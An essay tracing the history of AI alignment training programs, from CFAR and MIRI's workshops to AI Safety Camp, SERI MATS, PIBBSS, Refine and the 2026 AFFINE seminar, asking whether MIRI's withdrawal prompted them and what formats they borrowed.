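CFAR announced in September 2025 that it would hold workshops again after "about five years of hibernation", although it had held workshops in Prague in 2022. It had also tried out some classes at a summer camp that June, which Kingsley described as its first workshop-like event in a while. CFAR held a full workshop in California in November, its first since 2022 according to its *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program*, and scheduled another near Austin, Texas, for January 2026. *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* later announced one in the San Francisco Bay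 Area from 30 September to 4 October 2026.

The format resembles that of AIRCS, and many of the classes are old ones. About 25 participants and five instructors spend four and a half days in a large house, with classes, shared bedrooms and long evening conversations.

The new workshops have a different purpose. Salamon described them as something like a "rationality hobbyist convention, with visitors from many philosophical schools", and her announcement does not list recruiting for MIRI or AI safety among their aims. She advised people with a project they did not want to leave to consider waiting, because five days of thinking about their own thinking might disrupt their work. By contrast, the organisers of the 2015 summer program had wanted to show that such teaching could get people to start working on an important problem.

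She also advised people with a history of mania or psychosis not to come, or at least to talk to their psychiatrist first. She wrote that there was some evidence that meditation retreats, philosophy books and CFAR workshops could trigger an episode in people prone to one.

A former employee who worked at CFAR for three years, until 2019, strongly advised friends and family against attending. The former employee believed that some staff had not reliably put participants' interests first and had sometimes had undisclosed aims, but did not say whether recruiting for MIRI was one of those aims. The former employee thought that more than 95 percent of participants had not been affected, and gave no details. Another commenter replied that without specific examples, readers could not judge the warning and CFAR could not answer it.

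CFAR now also funds its workshops through participant fees, which range from $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income, and some participants can get financial aid. CFAR set the fees to roughly cover its costs, and its instructors all work part-time. AIRCS was free for participants because MIRI was paying to meet them. The new workshops can continue without a sponsor that needs recruits, as long as enough people want to pay for them.

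## Did the gap lead to the new programs?

Other people were running programs for new alignment researchers long before CFAR resumed its workshops in 2025. Four of the best documented are AI Safety Camp, SERI MATS (now called MATS), PIBBSS and Refine. One explanation is that people set up these programs to fill a gap left by MIRI's withdrawal in 2020.

If this explanation is right, the new programs should have started after early 2020, and their founders should have mentioned the gap when explaining why they started them. They should also have tried to recruit the same kind of people MIRI did. *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open*, the call for the 2019 edition, asked for mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers who seriously wanted to make technical progress on alignment, while AIRCS also accepted newcomers to the subject.

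A program's start after 2020 is weak evidence that the gap led to it, because many other things changed in those years. The founders' own statements are the most direct evidence of why they started it. If a program only took in people similar to those MIRI had trained, it may have filled the gap without having been started because of it.

| Program | Founders | First cohort | Early funders |
|---|---|---|---|
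| AI Safety Camp | Linda Linsefors and other volunteers | April 2018 | Private donors, MIRI, Centre for Effective Altruism |
| SERI MATS | Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop | Late 2021 (pilot) | Open Philanthropy |
| PIBBSS | Nora Ammann and TJ | June 2022 | Long-Term Future Fund |
| Refine | Adam Shimi | August 2022 | Long-Term Future Fund |

### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp started before the gap, so the gap can't explain it. In November 2017 Linda Linsefors, a theoretical physicist who had studied AI safety online for about a year, went to an effective altruism conference in London to look for people to do research with. She wanted a solution that would also help others in her position, and thought of renting a venue and inviting people to try to do research together. Tom McGrath, a mathematics PhD student, overheard her describing the idea and joined her. Remmelt Ellen, Nandi Schoots and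 David Kristoffersson joined soon after.

The organisers first planned a camp for July 2018, with a small pilot on Gran Canaria in April. Thirty-two people applied for the pilot, too many for the 12-person flat the organisers had booked, so they rented a whole hostel and held the full camp three months early. They accepted 25 people, 21 of whom could come. MIRI's summer program had already run for three years by then, and AIRCS had started two months before.

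MIRI gave the camp €3,223, nearly a quarter of the money the organisers raised. This was two years before MIRI withdrew, so the withdrawal cannot have prompted the camp.

The organisers' stated reason was that the field had few experts available to train newcomers. They wanted to use those experts' time efficiently and create a clear path from being interested in AI safety to doing research on it. This shortage already existed when MIRI's programs were busiest. The summer program turned away most of its applicants in 2018.

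The camp also sought some of the same people as MIRI. Agent foundations was one of four subject areas at the first camp, and the organisers offered "MIRI-style" projects on decision theory and embedded agency at the second, in Prague in October 2018, according to *What is the AI Safety Camp?*. Two programs can therefore compete for similar participants without one replacing the other.

The camp was not the only independent event of the period. *Two AI Safety events at EA Hotel in August* advertised a beginners' workshop in Blackpool, England, from 16 to 19 August 2019, while MIRI's last summer program was under way in California. The organisers did not know what would come of the workshop and told applicants that the main activity would be "trying to solve AI Safety". They planned a second event that month for people with some experience.

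The camp's origin was independent of the gap, but MIRI's withdrawal could still have made the camp more important, for example by sending it applicants who would otherwise have gone to Bodega Bay. There is no known evidence of this. When former participants later defended the camp to donors, they compared it with MATS, which they considered better but far more expensive.

### SERI MATS

Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop started the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program (MATS) at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). The pilot began around late October 2021. The organisers asked discussion leaders on AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course run from Cambridge, to recommend promising students. Ryan Kidd, one of the participants, told the podcaster Jacob Haimes in an interview that five people took part. Kidd advised the founders on how to run the program, and they invited him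 to help with the next round. He has helped lead the program ever since.

The date and subject both fit the explanation. The organisers wanted more people to work on alignment theory, by which they meant reasoning about alignment from first principles instead of running experiments. That is close to what the summer program had taught. But the gap they described was the lack of an obvious way for people to go from a reading group, such as AGI Safety Fundamentals, to research as a job. The organisers did not mention MIRI's former programs.

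The organisers gave a longer explanation in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, the call for the second cohort. They thought many people could become alignment researchers but faced ordinary obstacles: they knew no mentors, had nobody to discuss research with, lacked money or could not take a risk. The summer program had reduced some of these obstacles for 20 or 30 people a year. Linsefors had faced some of them in 2017, when the program was still running, so the organisers could have observed them at any time in the previous five years.

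MATS looked for people whose training was similar to that of MIRI's participants, but who were at a later stage. The ideal applicant had done technical research in a subject such as mathematics, computer science, physics or neuroscience, and knew as much about alignment as a graduate of the introductory course. Someone who applied to MATS in 2022 might well have applied to the summer program in 2019, but many AIRCS participants would not have qualified for MATS.

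MATS was also connected to MIRI through Evan Hubinger, the only mentor in its pilot, who had attended the summer program twice and worked at MIRI. He had been mentoring a few newcomers on his own since 2020, and MATS let him mentor a larger group. MIRI's pause may have given him more time to mentor, or made him feel more strongly that somebody should, but he is not known to have said either.

Of the second cohort's six mentors, only Hubinger was on MIRI's staff. *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* lists 17 mentors for the third cohort, including Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director. MIRI no longer had a workshop or summer program where he could meet potential researchers, and he offered to mentor people through another organization's program.

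Soares's participation is the best evidence that MATS filled part of the gap MIRI left. MATS taught alignment theory to technically trained people, and MIRI staff worked with some of them. But its founders were responding to the number of people coming out of an introductory course, so the evidence does not support the claim that MIRI's withdrawal prompted them to start it.

### PIBBSS

Nora Ammann and a co-organiser known as TJ set up the fellowship on Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS). The first edition ran from mid-June to early September 2022, with 20 fellows and 14 mentors. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for it.

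The organisers of PIBBSS thought that alignment researchers could learn a lot from other systems that behave in complex or intelligent ways, such as brains, ecosystems and institutions. One of their examples was *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which drew on human evolution to analyse trained AI systems. But few alignment researchers have time to master evolutionary biology, and most biologists have no reason to study alignment. PIBBSS paid people from other fields to work with an alignment researcher on a comparison of this kind.

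One proposed project started from the question of why the tropics have so many species, which some ecologists explain by the amount of energy available there. The organisers observed that many rainforest species get their energy in fairly simple, specialised ways, whereas places with little energy have fewer species, several of which rely on more general intelligence to find food. They wanted an ecologist to check whether this pattern holds elsewhere. If it does, it might help predict whether plentiful computing power will favour many specialised AI services or a few general-purpose agents.

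PIBBSS was open to researchers, such as ecologists, for whom MIRI had not designed its programs. The organisers advertised it on a mailing list for computational biologists, and in their call for applicants, *What can we learn from biological and social systems*, they asked for researchers in fields such as neuroscience, linguistics and sociology. About five of the first fellows came from philosophy, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, four from physics and complex systems, and three from biology. The others were economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. Applicants needed graduate-level research experience, which MIRI's summer program had not required.

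There was some overlap in the kinds of people the programs recruited. Philosophers and physicists can be good at agent foundations, and AIRCS had once invited an economist. Many PIBBSS fellows were new to AI risk, like many AIRCS participants. But Ammann and TJ wanted fellows for what they already knew about their own fields, while MIRI wanted people who could take up its research. PIBBSS started after 2020, but its stated purpose and choice of participants suggest that it was independent of MIRI's withdrawal.

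### Refine

Refine comes closest to passing the test. Adam Shimi, one of the newcomers Hubinger had mentored in 2020, announced it in 2022. It was a three-month program for people who wanted to become independent researchers in conceptual alignment, which mainly uses argument and theory to study what the alignment problem is and how it could be solved. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for it, and Conjecture, an AI safety company in London where Shimi worked, hosted it.

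Shimi saw "a gaping hole in the alignment training ecosystem". He wrote that no program was dedicated to creating independent conceptual researchers and helping them build their own research agendas. He named AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS as the existing programs, but objected that their participants mostly worked under a researcher on an established research direction. He did not mention the Summer Fellows Program or AIRCS.

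Shimi's omission of MIRI's programs is only weak evidence about the origin of the gap. He was comparing Refine with programs that an applicant could join in 2022, and MIRI's had not run for two years, so he had no particular reason to list them. He knew MIRI's work, since he put essays by Soares and Hubinger on Refine's reading list, and he may well have known about its programs too. The gap he noticed in 2022 might have opened in 2020, or it might always have existed.

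Shimi explained his reasons at greater length that July, in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). He believed that no existing approach would solve alignment by itself and that the field needed many more people working from different angles. He described three obstacles:

- Newcomers learned from established researchers, and took over their assumptions about what the problem was.
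- Many people wrongly believed that they had to read all the earlier work, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning.
- People who started alone got almost no feedback, because they did not know anyone to ask.

Shimi also wrote that the idea grew mostly out of his "own frustrations" with how slowly conceptual research was growing, and out of a plan for an independent laboratory with Jessica Cooper. His model was Y Combinator, a company that helps founders start technology businesses. He didn't mention MIRI's withdrawal, although this would have been a natural place to do so if it had been an important reason. The omission is therefore stronger evidence against its importance than the omission from the first announcement, but his frustrations could have included the loss of MIRI's programs without his saying so.

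The summer program would have filled part of the hole if it had continued. Its organisers wanted participants to learn to find good research questions, and participants could write about whatever they liked on the writing day. MIRI's researchers had also told study groups not to read everything before trying to contribute, which was one of Shimi's points. But the program gave participants a grounding in "the MIRI perspective", and Shimi objected to passing on assumptions this way. It also lasted only two or three weeks and did not pay people to develop an agenda afterwards. Shimi could have had the same reasons for starting Refine even if the summer program had still been running.

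Shimi was also looking for somewhat different people than MIRI had. He cared most about persistence and resourcefulness, then about access to unusual ideas, and then about understanding of alignment. MIRI had looked for mathematicians with a particular research taste and for programmers who liked Haskell. But both wanted people who could work on confusing questions without much guidance, and some of the people Shimi chose already knew the field well. Of the five members of his first cohort, two had been deeply involved in the field, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. One member, Linsefors, had started AI Safety Camp.

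Refine arguably filled part of the gap that MIRI had left, but the summer program had never offered months of paid support for independent research, and much of the gap Shimi described existed before MIRI withdrew. There is no good evidence that the gap MIRI left prompted him to start Refine.

### Other explanations

No founder or early mentor of any of the four programs is known to have said that the end of MIRI's training prompted them to act. Some may have had reasons they did not publish, or discussed MIRI's absence in private. But they had a clear opportunity to respond to that absence in October 2021, when Salamon offered to run more workshops with outside support. SERI's trial began at about the same time, but its organisers recruited through the Cambridge course, and there is no sign that they or the founders of PIBBSS or Refine took up her offer.

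Funding is a more convincing explanation for the timing of the later programs. *Timeline of AI safety* estimates that Jaan Tallinn, a major private donor, increased his grants to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021, with much of the money going to AI safety. He gave more mostly because the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum had risen and he had made a pledge in 2020. The FTX Future Fund, financed by people at a cryptocurrency exchange, also began to support AI safety in 2022, but it collapsed with the exchange that November.

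Kidd remembered the summer of 2022 as a time when "everyone was getting their project funded". Many training projects started around then, and he thought MATS was one of the few that survived. He said MATS never took money from FTX. Open Philanthropy paid for much of its growth. It had supported the program in November 2021 and recommended $1,008,127 for the second cohort the following April, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program (2022)*. For the third cohort, it recommended $2,047,268 through a nonprofit that handled some of the program's money. It recommended another $1,538,000 through AI Safety Support, which had started in 2020.

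These sums made it possible to run programs that paid dozens of people to do research for months. Volunteers could not have done that with the few small donations that were enough to start the ten-day AI Safety Camp in 2018. That first camp cost €11,572, or about €550 per participant, and nobody received a salary. PIBBSS paid each fellow $3,000 a month, which comes to roughly $180,000 for 20 people over the summer, before travel and retreats. Refine paid about the same monthly rate and also covered housing. A scholar who completed the whole second MATS program received $22,000.

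More money does not explain why the founders chose these particular designs, and a small pilot such as the first MATS did not need millions. Growing interest in alignment explains more about MATS. By 2021, graduates of the introductory course wanted something to do next, and new organisations such as Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center had begun work. Interest grew much faster after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, but all four programs had started by then.

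The pandemic also weakens the evidence from the programs' dates, because it made residential programs difficult for everyone in 2020 and much of 2021. PIBBSS held retreats near Oxford and Prague, MATS brought its second cohort to Berkeley, and Refine gathered its participants in France and then London. Programs like these would probably have started in 2022 rather than 2020 even if MIRI had not lost confidence in its research.

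The founders could also find more mentors than before. In 2018 there were few alignment teams outside MIRI, and the organisers of the first AI Safety Camp found that many senior researchers were slow to answer requests for advice. MATS still considered mentors' time its main limit in 2022, but it had six mentors that summer and 17 by the next cohort. PIBBSS found 14 for its first edition. Most of these mentors did not work at MIRI, so other organisers could now offer training that had once depended heavily on MIRI's staff.

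Some of the new mentors, including Hubinger and John Wentworth, had been through MIRI's training. Wentworth became a MATS mentor in 2022, and both agreed to judge the research that came out of Refine. MIRI's programs helped their successors mainly through the researchers they had brought together before the programs ended. The evidence for this influence is stronger than the evidence for any effect of the gap.

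## What did the new programs take from MIRI's formats?

People who had been through MIRI's training could also have taken its methods with them. Several of the later programs resemble MIRI's, in that participants live together, practise careful reasoning, choose their own questions or publish their thoughts on a set day. But people in many fields hold retreats and set writing deadlines, so two programs can look alike without being connected.

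The best evidence of borrowing would be an organiser's statement that a practice came from MIRI. Weaker evidence would be that someone came across a practice at MIRI and later helped run a program that used it, since that person may also have had other models. A resemblance alone shows very little.

The organisers of Refine, PIBBSS and early SERI MATS are not known to have said that they copied anything from MIRI's programs. The closest statement comes from the organisers of AFFINE, a month-long seminar on alignment theory that first ran in 2026. When they later asked for money to prepare a second seminar, they listed "Study Wentworth MATS program & MIRI workshops for insights" as one of the next steps. They evidently thought MIRI's workshops were worth learning from but had not yet studied them.

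| Program | Length | Living arrangements and pay | Main activities | Who chose the questions | Link to jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer Fellows Program (2015–2019) | Two to three weeks | On site; free food and lodging | CFAR classes, MIRI's research agenda, joint research, a writing day in the last two editions | MIRI for the teaching, participants for the writing day | MIRI hired some participants |
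| AIRCS (2018–2020) | Four to five days | On site; free, with travel | CFAR classes, talks and conversations about AI risk | Mostly the staff | Part of MIRI's hiring process |
| Early SERI MATS (2021–2022) | Six-week trial, then about 14 weeks | Shared housing; up to $22,000 in the second cohort | Reading, then research under a mentor | The mentor at first | Many possible employers |
| PIBBSS (2022) | 12 weeks | Retreats; $3,000 a month | Reading group, then a project with a mentor | Fellow and mentor, between their two fields | No single employer |
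| Refine (2022) | Three months | Housing; about $3,000 a month | Study of the field, own research, blog post days | The participant | Help with finding funding |
| AFFINE (2026) | One month | On site; free food and lodging | Peer teaching, talks, discussion | The participant, for topics to learn | Possible longer fellowship |

### The people who took part in both

Evan Hubinger, twice a summer fellow, is the most important personal link. He began mentoring Adam Shimi two years before Refine and was the only mentor in the SERI MATS trial. According to *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, he picked the texts participants worked on and judged who would advance to original research with a mentor.

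The trial's organisers expected 10 to 15 finished posts, one from each participant, which suggests more participants than the five Ryan Kidd remembered. Kidd may have been counting only those who reached the next stage.

Other people moved from MIRI's program to the later ones. Pace lists posts by Hubinger, John Wentworth and Daniel Kokotajlo from the 2019 writing day, and *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort* (2023) lists all three among its 15 mentors. Vojta Kovařík wrote two posts that day, and the MIRI researcher Abram Demski wrote one. Both became mentors at AFFINE.

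Two of Refine's five participants had attended MIRI's program in 2018. One was Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, whose posts appear in *Refine*, an index of writing about the incubator that Ruby and Bagiński edited. The other was Linda Linsefors, who wrote three posts during the 2018 writing day. CHAI (2018) lists her and Hubinger among MIRI's participants in a weekend workshop for research interns that August. She later mentored at AFFINE. But she had helped run the first AI Safety Camp before she attended MIRI's program, so she already had experience as an organiser.

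Mateusz Bagiński, who created AFFINE, was one of the two editors of the Refine index. His mentor when he was a PIBBSS fellow in 2024 was Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had worked on alignment at MIRI for about seven years. Bagiński himself is not on the lists of writing-day authors.

These careers show that the later organisers had ways to hear about MIRI's methods, but not that anyone used them, since a mentor usually has little say in how a program works. SERI MATS was a partial exception because its organisers were willing to be very flexible about what each mentor wanted. Wentworth had his own group there, which AFFINE's organisers wanted to study alongside MIRI's workshops. If any of the summer program's teaching survived in SERI MATS, it may have been in groups like his, but Wentworth is not known to have named MIRI's program as a model.

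### Living together and practising rationality

The later programs had their own reasons for housing people together. The organisers of the second SERI MATS cohort thought shared housing and offices would help new ideas develop. In *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, they cited promising collaboration in the housing and offices of their own trial rather than anything at Bodega Bay.

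AFFINE was more like the summer program. Participants lived in a chateau in Hostačov, in the Czech countryside, and could not hold even a part-time job while attending. The 2019 Summer Fellows had a similar rule. AFFINE's organisers chose the countryside to keep people away from city distractions, and Demski told donors he had attended a much shorter event at the same chateau and found the walks good for thinking and conversation. He did not mention MIRI's program. Residential programs are common in education, so the similarity is weak evidence that AFFINE borrowed the format from MIRI.

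MIRI had relied on CFAR for rationality training, but CFAR does not appear as an organiser or supporter of any later program. The third SERI MATS cohort was to include workshops on "model-building and rationality", according to *SERI MATS Program* (2022). Refine started with a week of reading, discussion and exercises about epistemology, the study of how people come to know things. Like CFAR's classes, these sessions were meant to get people to examine their own thinking. But Shimi mostly taught his own ideas about research, such as which mistakes are productive, whereas AIRCS participants had also practised on problems in their personal lives.

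AFFINE had a closer match to one part of AIRCS, circling, the group conversation about feelings that had puzzled Arthur. AFFINE's organiser Sofie Meyer, a cognitive neuroscientist who looked after participants' wellbeing, had trained for six months to lead it. The organisers also invited participants to arrange their own circling sessions. People also practise circling outside MIRI and CFAR, and there is no known connection between Meyer's training and AIRCS.

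### Refine and self-chosen questions

Shimi did not want Refine's participants to work on his ideas or on Conjecture's. Refine resembled MIRI's writing day in this respect, but it lasted three months and provided a stipend, housing and travel.

Under Shimi's plan, participants would spend the first month discussing what the alignment problem is and comparing existing approaches, looking for the assumptions behind each to build a rough map of the field. In the remaining two months they would come up with "research bets", ideas promising enough to try for a few months, and test, change or abandon them. Each participant was supposed to finish with one bet to investigate over the next six months, and Shimi would help them apply for funding.

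Shimi had modelled Refine on Y Combinator. Hubinger could still have passed on MIRI's habits to him, but what is known of their work together does not much resemble Refine. MIRI named Shimi's explanation of universality as the result of that work, and Hubinger's participants in the SERI MATS trial did something similar. Each took an existing piece of research, usually a forum post, and wrote a clearer explanation that also extended it. Hubinger may therefore have brought a method from his 2020 mentoring into SERI MATS, but the summer program had used a different one.

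Refine's blog post days are a more plausible case of borrowing. Participants wrote up their ideas and published them on the Alignment Forum, as MIRI's participants had done in 2018 and 2019. The first day followed the week on epistemology, and the second followed a week of research on participants' own questions. Shimi observed in *Refine's Second Blog Post Day* that even the people who did not finish a post had done interesting research or reading while trying to write one. He announced the third on a Monday for that Friday, and some participants used the whole week. It was mainly for getting feedback, and he planned to work in October on making their ideas clearer to readers.

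Hubinger, Linsefors and Gietelink Oldenziel had all taken part in a MIRI writing day, so at least three people close to Shimi could have described one to him. But Shimi ran the blog post days himself, and he is not known to have said where the idea came from. He wrote regularly for the Alignment Forum and could easily have thought of setting a deadline for posts on his own.

### Refine's results

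Refine ended after one cohort. Shimi had wanted to produce independent researchers whose agendas were radically different from existing ones. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), he judged that none of the five participants had become one. Two were pursuing their own research bets, but not radically different ones. One was still working out a bet, one had found a neglected opportunity to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

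Despite this result, the participants were happy with the program. In a survey at the end, all five said they would highly recommend it and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. They had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants understood the problem deeply. These opinions come from people involved in the program or in contact with it, and five participants are too few to show much. But Shimi's target was also unusually strict. A single new researcher would have been enough by the standard Soares had applied to MIRI's 2015 program.

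Shimi gave several reasons for missing the target:

- He had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and people interested in rationality, so the applicants were too much alike. He had no realistic chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist.
- He had not selected hard enough for people who wanted to start conceptual research immediately, could cope with working alone, produced their own ideas and learned from mistakes. Most participants did well on these points, but all of them needed to improve on at least one.
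- He had given the program too little structure. It had consisted mostly of discussing two of his own concepts and giving feedback on ideas.

Refine's trouble with recruitment concerns the audience it shared with MIRI more than the format. Refine looked for unusual thinkers in the same circles where MIRI was well known, and two of the five people it chose had already attended MIRI's program. Shimi added that even PIBBSS, which had a more varied group, had difficulty recruiting from the fields furthest from alignment.

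Of Shimi's reasons, only the lack of structure concerns the format. It suggests that newcomers need more than the freedom to choose a question. Shimi wished he had included more exercises, early practice at finding holes in ideas about alignment, and a tour of current research. The tour sounds much like the map of the field he had planned for the first month, so he seems not to have fully carried out that plan. MIRI's summer program had included similar teaching, so Refine may have suffered here from being less like it. None of Shimi's reasons involved living together or the blog post days.

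Shimi had also come to doubt Refine's aim of training new people to find new directions, because he thought it left the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to somebody else. He had a plan for working on that question himself with a team at Conjecture, and he considered himself worse at running training programs than nearly everyone else who ran them. SERI MATS was growing, and its organisers seemed open to some of Refine's ideas.

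### Mentors from many organisations

Hubinger's role in the SERI MATS trial is the clearest case of a MIRI researcher doing something comparable to the summer program's joint research days. The trial differed in that Hubinger chose the material and judged the results, and participants did not reach original research until the next stage.

From the second cohort onwards, SERI MATS used an apprenticeship model. For four weeks, scholars read about a mentor's research agenda for about ten hours a week and discussed it online. They then did a two-week "research sprint" to see whether they and the mentor suited each other. Those who did well went to Berkeley for eight weeks of full-time research.

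The organisers believed that working one-to-one with a mentor was the quickest way to learn alignment research, and that many people would learn less from reading alone. They also thought scholars could help mentors as research assistants. For the first few months they generally preferred scholars to work on the mentor's agenda, although their long-term aim was to produce researchers with their own agendas. In the third cohort, people could apply with their own proposals, but the organisers warned that this route would probably be more selective.

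SERI MATS, the longer program, gave scholars much more time to work between conversations with experts, but not necessarily more time with an expert. Mentors in the third cohort were to meet scholars for one to two hours a week, or 8 to 16 hours over the eight weeks in Berkeley. A summer fellow in 2016 could have spent that long with MIRI's researchers during the three days of joint work, though alongside other participants.

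PIBBSS also paired people with mentors, but its fellows were not apprentices in the same sense, since they knew more about their own fields than the mentors did. MIRI's researchers had taught newcomers the subject they themselves worked on, so PIBBSS shares little with MIRI's programs beyond the use of experienced researchers as guides. The first edition of PIBBSS included a six-week reading group, and Nora and Dusan's *Retrospective* covers a second summer edition that ran from June to September 2023. The program has kept its basic design. For the summer of 2026 it offered three months in London with a mentor, $4,000 a month and help with housing.

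### AFFINE

AFFINE's organisers thought that most training programs pushed newcomers towards problems with quick, measurable results. They wanted people to spend a month understanding why superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, is hard to align. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) budgeted $179,520 for a seminar of about 35 people. A private donor covered the cost in February, and the seminar ran from 28 April to 28 May with 30 participants.

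Attendance was free, and some money was available for travel. The call for applications, *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, particularly encouraged people who had not yet studied alignment in depth. According to the call, the month would be spent learning, explaining and debating rather than producing new research.

Participants chose a topic, read and talked about it until they understood it, and then taught it to someone else. They used an app to find reading material and mark which topics they could explain, so others could arrange a session with them. The organisers thought there were too few good mentors to teach everyone individually. They also believed that having a mentor discouraged people from taking initiative, and that teaching a subject forced people to rethink it. Talks and workshops took up four days a week, and participants offered their own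 sessions on two more.

Mentors also took part, some for the whole month and others for shorter periods. Besides Demski, Linsefors and Kovařík, they included Vanessa Kosoy, whose work on infra-Bayesianism MIRI had praised in 2020, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Demski's presence is good evidence of continuity in the subject, since he had worked on agent foundations at MIRI and been at the summer program in 2018 and 2019.

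The vocabulary in *AFFINE a retrospective* suggests a closer connection. The retrospective describes "transmitting" and "receiving" at a whiteboard, and the organisers wanted the app to match people for this. MIRI's 2019 guide for study groups had divided conversations into the same two roles, and Demski was on MIRI's research team when it published the guide. The organisers do not explain where they got the terms, but such specific vocabulary is better evidence of MIRI's influence than the fact that each group lived together.

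Unlike MIRI's writing day, AFFINE required no output. Participants found this hard to believe and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. One participant recalled that halfway through the month, the organisers called a compulsory meeting and told everyone to stop, because they were focusing far too much on producing visible results. The organisers concluded that they should have stated the goal plainly from the start.

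The organisers attributed the disbelief to how the world normally works, but their own plans may have contributed. They had told applicants in the call that, if there was enough money, about ten of them could continue in a year-long fellowship, chosen partly for how well they worked with others. Participants therefore had some reason to think they were being assessed, even if not on their output. Arthur had faced a more serious version of this problem at AIRCS.

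#### Objections to the plan

Johannes C. Mayer, an alignment researcher, objected before the seminar that the organisers had no clear account of the skills they wanted to teach. When he had tried to teach alignment research, people avoided the hard problems by reading more or learning more mathematics, because it was clear how to do those things. He thought a month of studying the literature could become another way to avoid the hard problems. Bagiński replied that the organisers knew about this danger and would try to teach research skills, but expected most people not to acquire them. He thought participants first had to learn what others had tried and why it had failed.

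MIRI's advice to study groups had been closer to Mayer's view. Mayer nevertheless became one of AFFINE's mentors. The organisers later decided that the next seminar should start with a clearer curriculum, then have fewer scheduled activities and more time at the whiteboard.

Linsefors criticised a different part of the written proposal, which had participants settle into fixed groups of three to five people in the second week. One of the organisers agreed that people would need to keep mixing to teach one another what they had learned. Ngo worried about the message and wanted participants to leave with a sense of why alignment is interesting. He thought setting out to solve an extremely difficult problem was a poor way to find promising ideas.

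#### What participants reported

A month after the seminar, participants rated how strongly they would recommend it at an average of 9.1 out of 10. They rated its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6, its long-term effect on their productivity at 8, and its effect on their mental state at 8.1. On average, they were still in contact with 7.3 people they had met there.

These scores show that participants enjoyed the seminar and thought it had helped them, but not whether they became better researchers. After one month, nobody could know the long-term effect on productivity. There was no comparison group, and participants rated their own understanding just after spending a month trying to improve it. The organisers warned readers not to take the numbers seriously, though they also called them "really good". They thought the proper measure would be how freely participants had learned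 to think, which they admitted they could not measure.

Some AFFINE participants wanted to work in governance or public communication rather than research. The organisers at first saw this as a flaw in a theory seminar, and were surprised when these participants later said AFFINE had been much more useful to them than events about governance. The organisers now want to include such people deliberately.

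#### Questions and answers in the age of capable AI

The organisers also had a newer reason for teaching people to find good questions. They observed that AI systems were improving fastest at clearly stated problems whose answers could be checked reliably, such as those in programming and technical mathematics. Developers can reward a system for a correct proof more easily than for a good way of framing a confused subject. Demski told the organisers that with Anthropic's Claude 4.8 he could "just keep going and keep making progress", and the organisers found a newer model, Fable, much better still at technical mathematical research.

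If this continues, researchers may hand much of the work on aligning superintelligence to weaker AI systems. The organisers expected that, even if those systems were trustworthy, people would find it hard to judge work they could not do themselves, and the systems would remain worse at problems nobody had yet stated clearly. Progress would then depend on the few people who understood the problem well enough to ask the right questions.

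The first part of this argument is fairly strong, because checkable answers do make training easier. The second part is a forecast. AI systems might also learn to frame problems well, and the human skill would then lose its special value. Even if the skill becomes decisive, a month-long program in a chateau may not be able to teach it. MIRI and CFAR already wanted the 2019 summer fellows to be able to "locate a good question" (*MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open*), well before AI systems could do much of the technical work. AFFINE's organisers have kept that aim and added an argument that it is urgent.

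They planned a second seminar for the following January, hoped to start a longer fellowship, and were discussing a collaboration with the organisers of PIBBSS. Their page on Manifund, a fundraising site, lists a $10,000 donation for preparing the event.

### Longer programs without a single employer

The new programs differed from MIRI's formats most in length and pay. MIRI's summer fellows had two or three weeks, mostly for learning. Refine, PIBBSS and SERI MATS lasted about three months and paid participants, so they could do research without another income. AFFINE was longer than MIRI's summer program but, like it, mainly offered free food and lodging. Its organisers had not secured stipends when they invited applications.

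The later programs also did not select people for a single employer. *SERI MATS Program* named thirteen organisations where scholars might work afterwards, including MIRI, Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research. Scholars could also continue in universities or apply for grants to work alone. Refine's participants had no obligation to Conjecture.

The new programs still selected their applicants. Each SERI MATS mentor set questions for applicants, and the organisers said they would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one, because mentors had so little time. The research sprint resembled MIRI's job trials because both sides worked together before making a longer commitment. Shimi also gave Refine's applicants a work task. These are ordinary ways to choose people, and there is no sign that the organisers took them from MIRI. MIRI's 2026 governance fellowship, which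 was partly a way to hire, is closer to the old arrangement.

Having many mentors also protected SERI MATS from the kind of decision that ended AIRCS. Its organisers supported several research agendas so that they would not all fail if one did. If one mentor lost hope in an agenda, the other mentors could continue. Refine did not need an employer's support either, but it depended on Shimi, and it ended when he decided his time was better spent on research.
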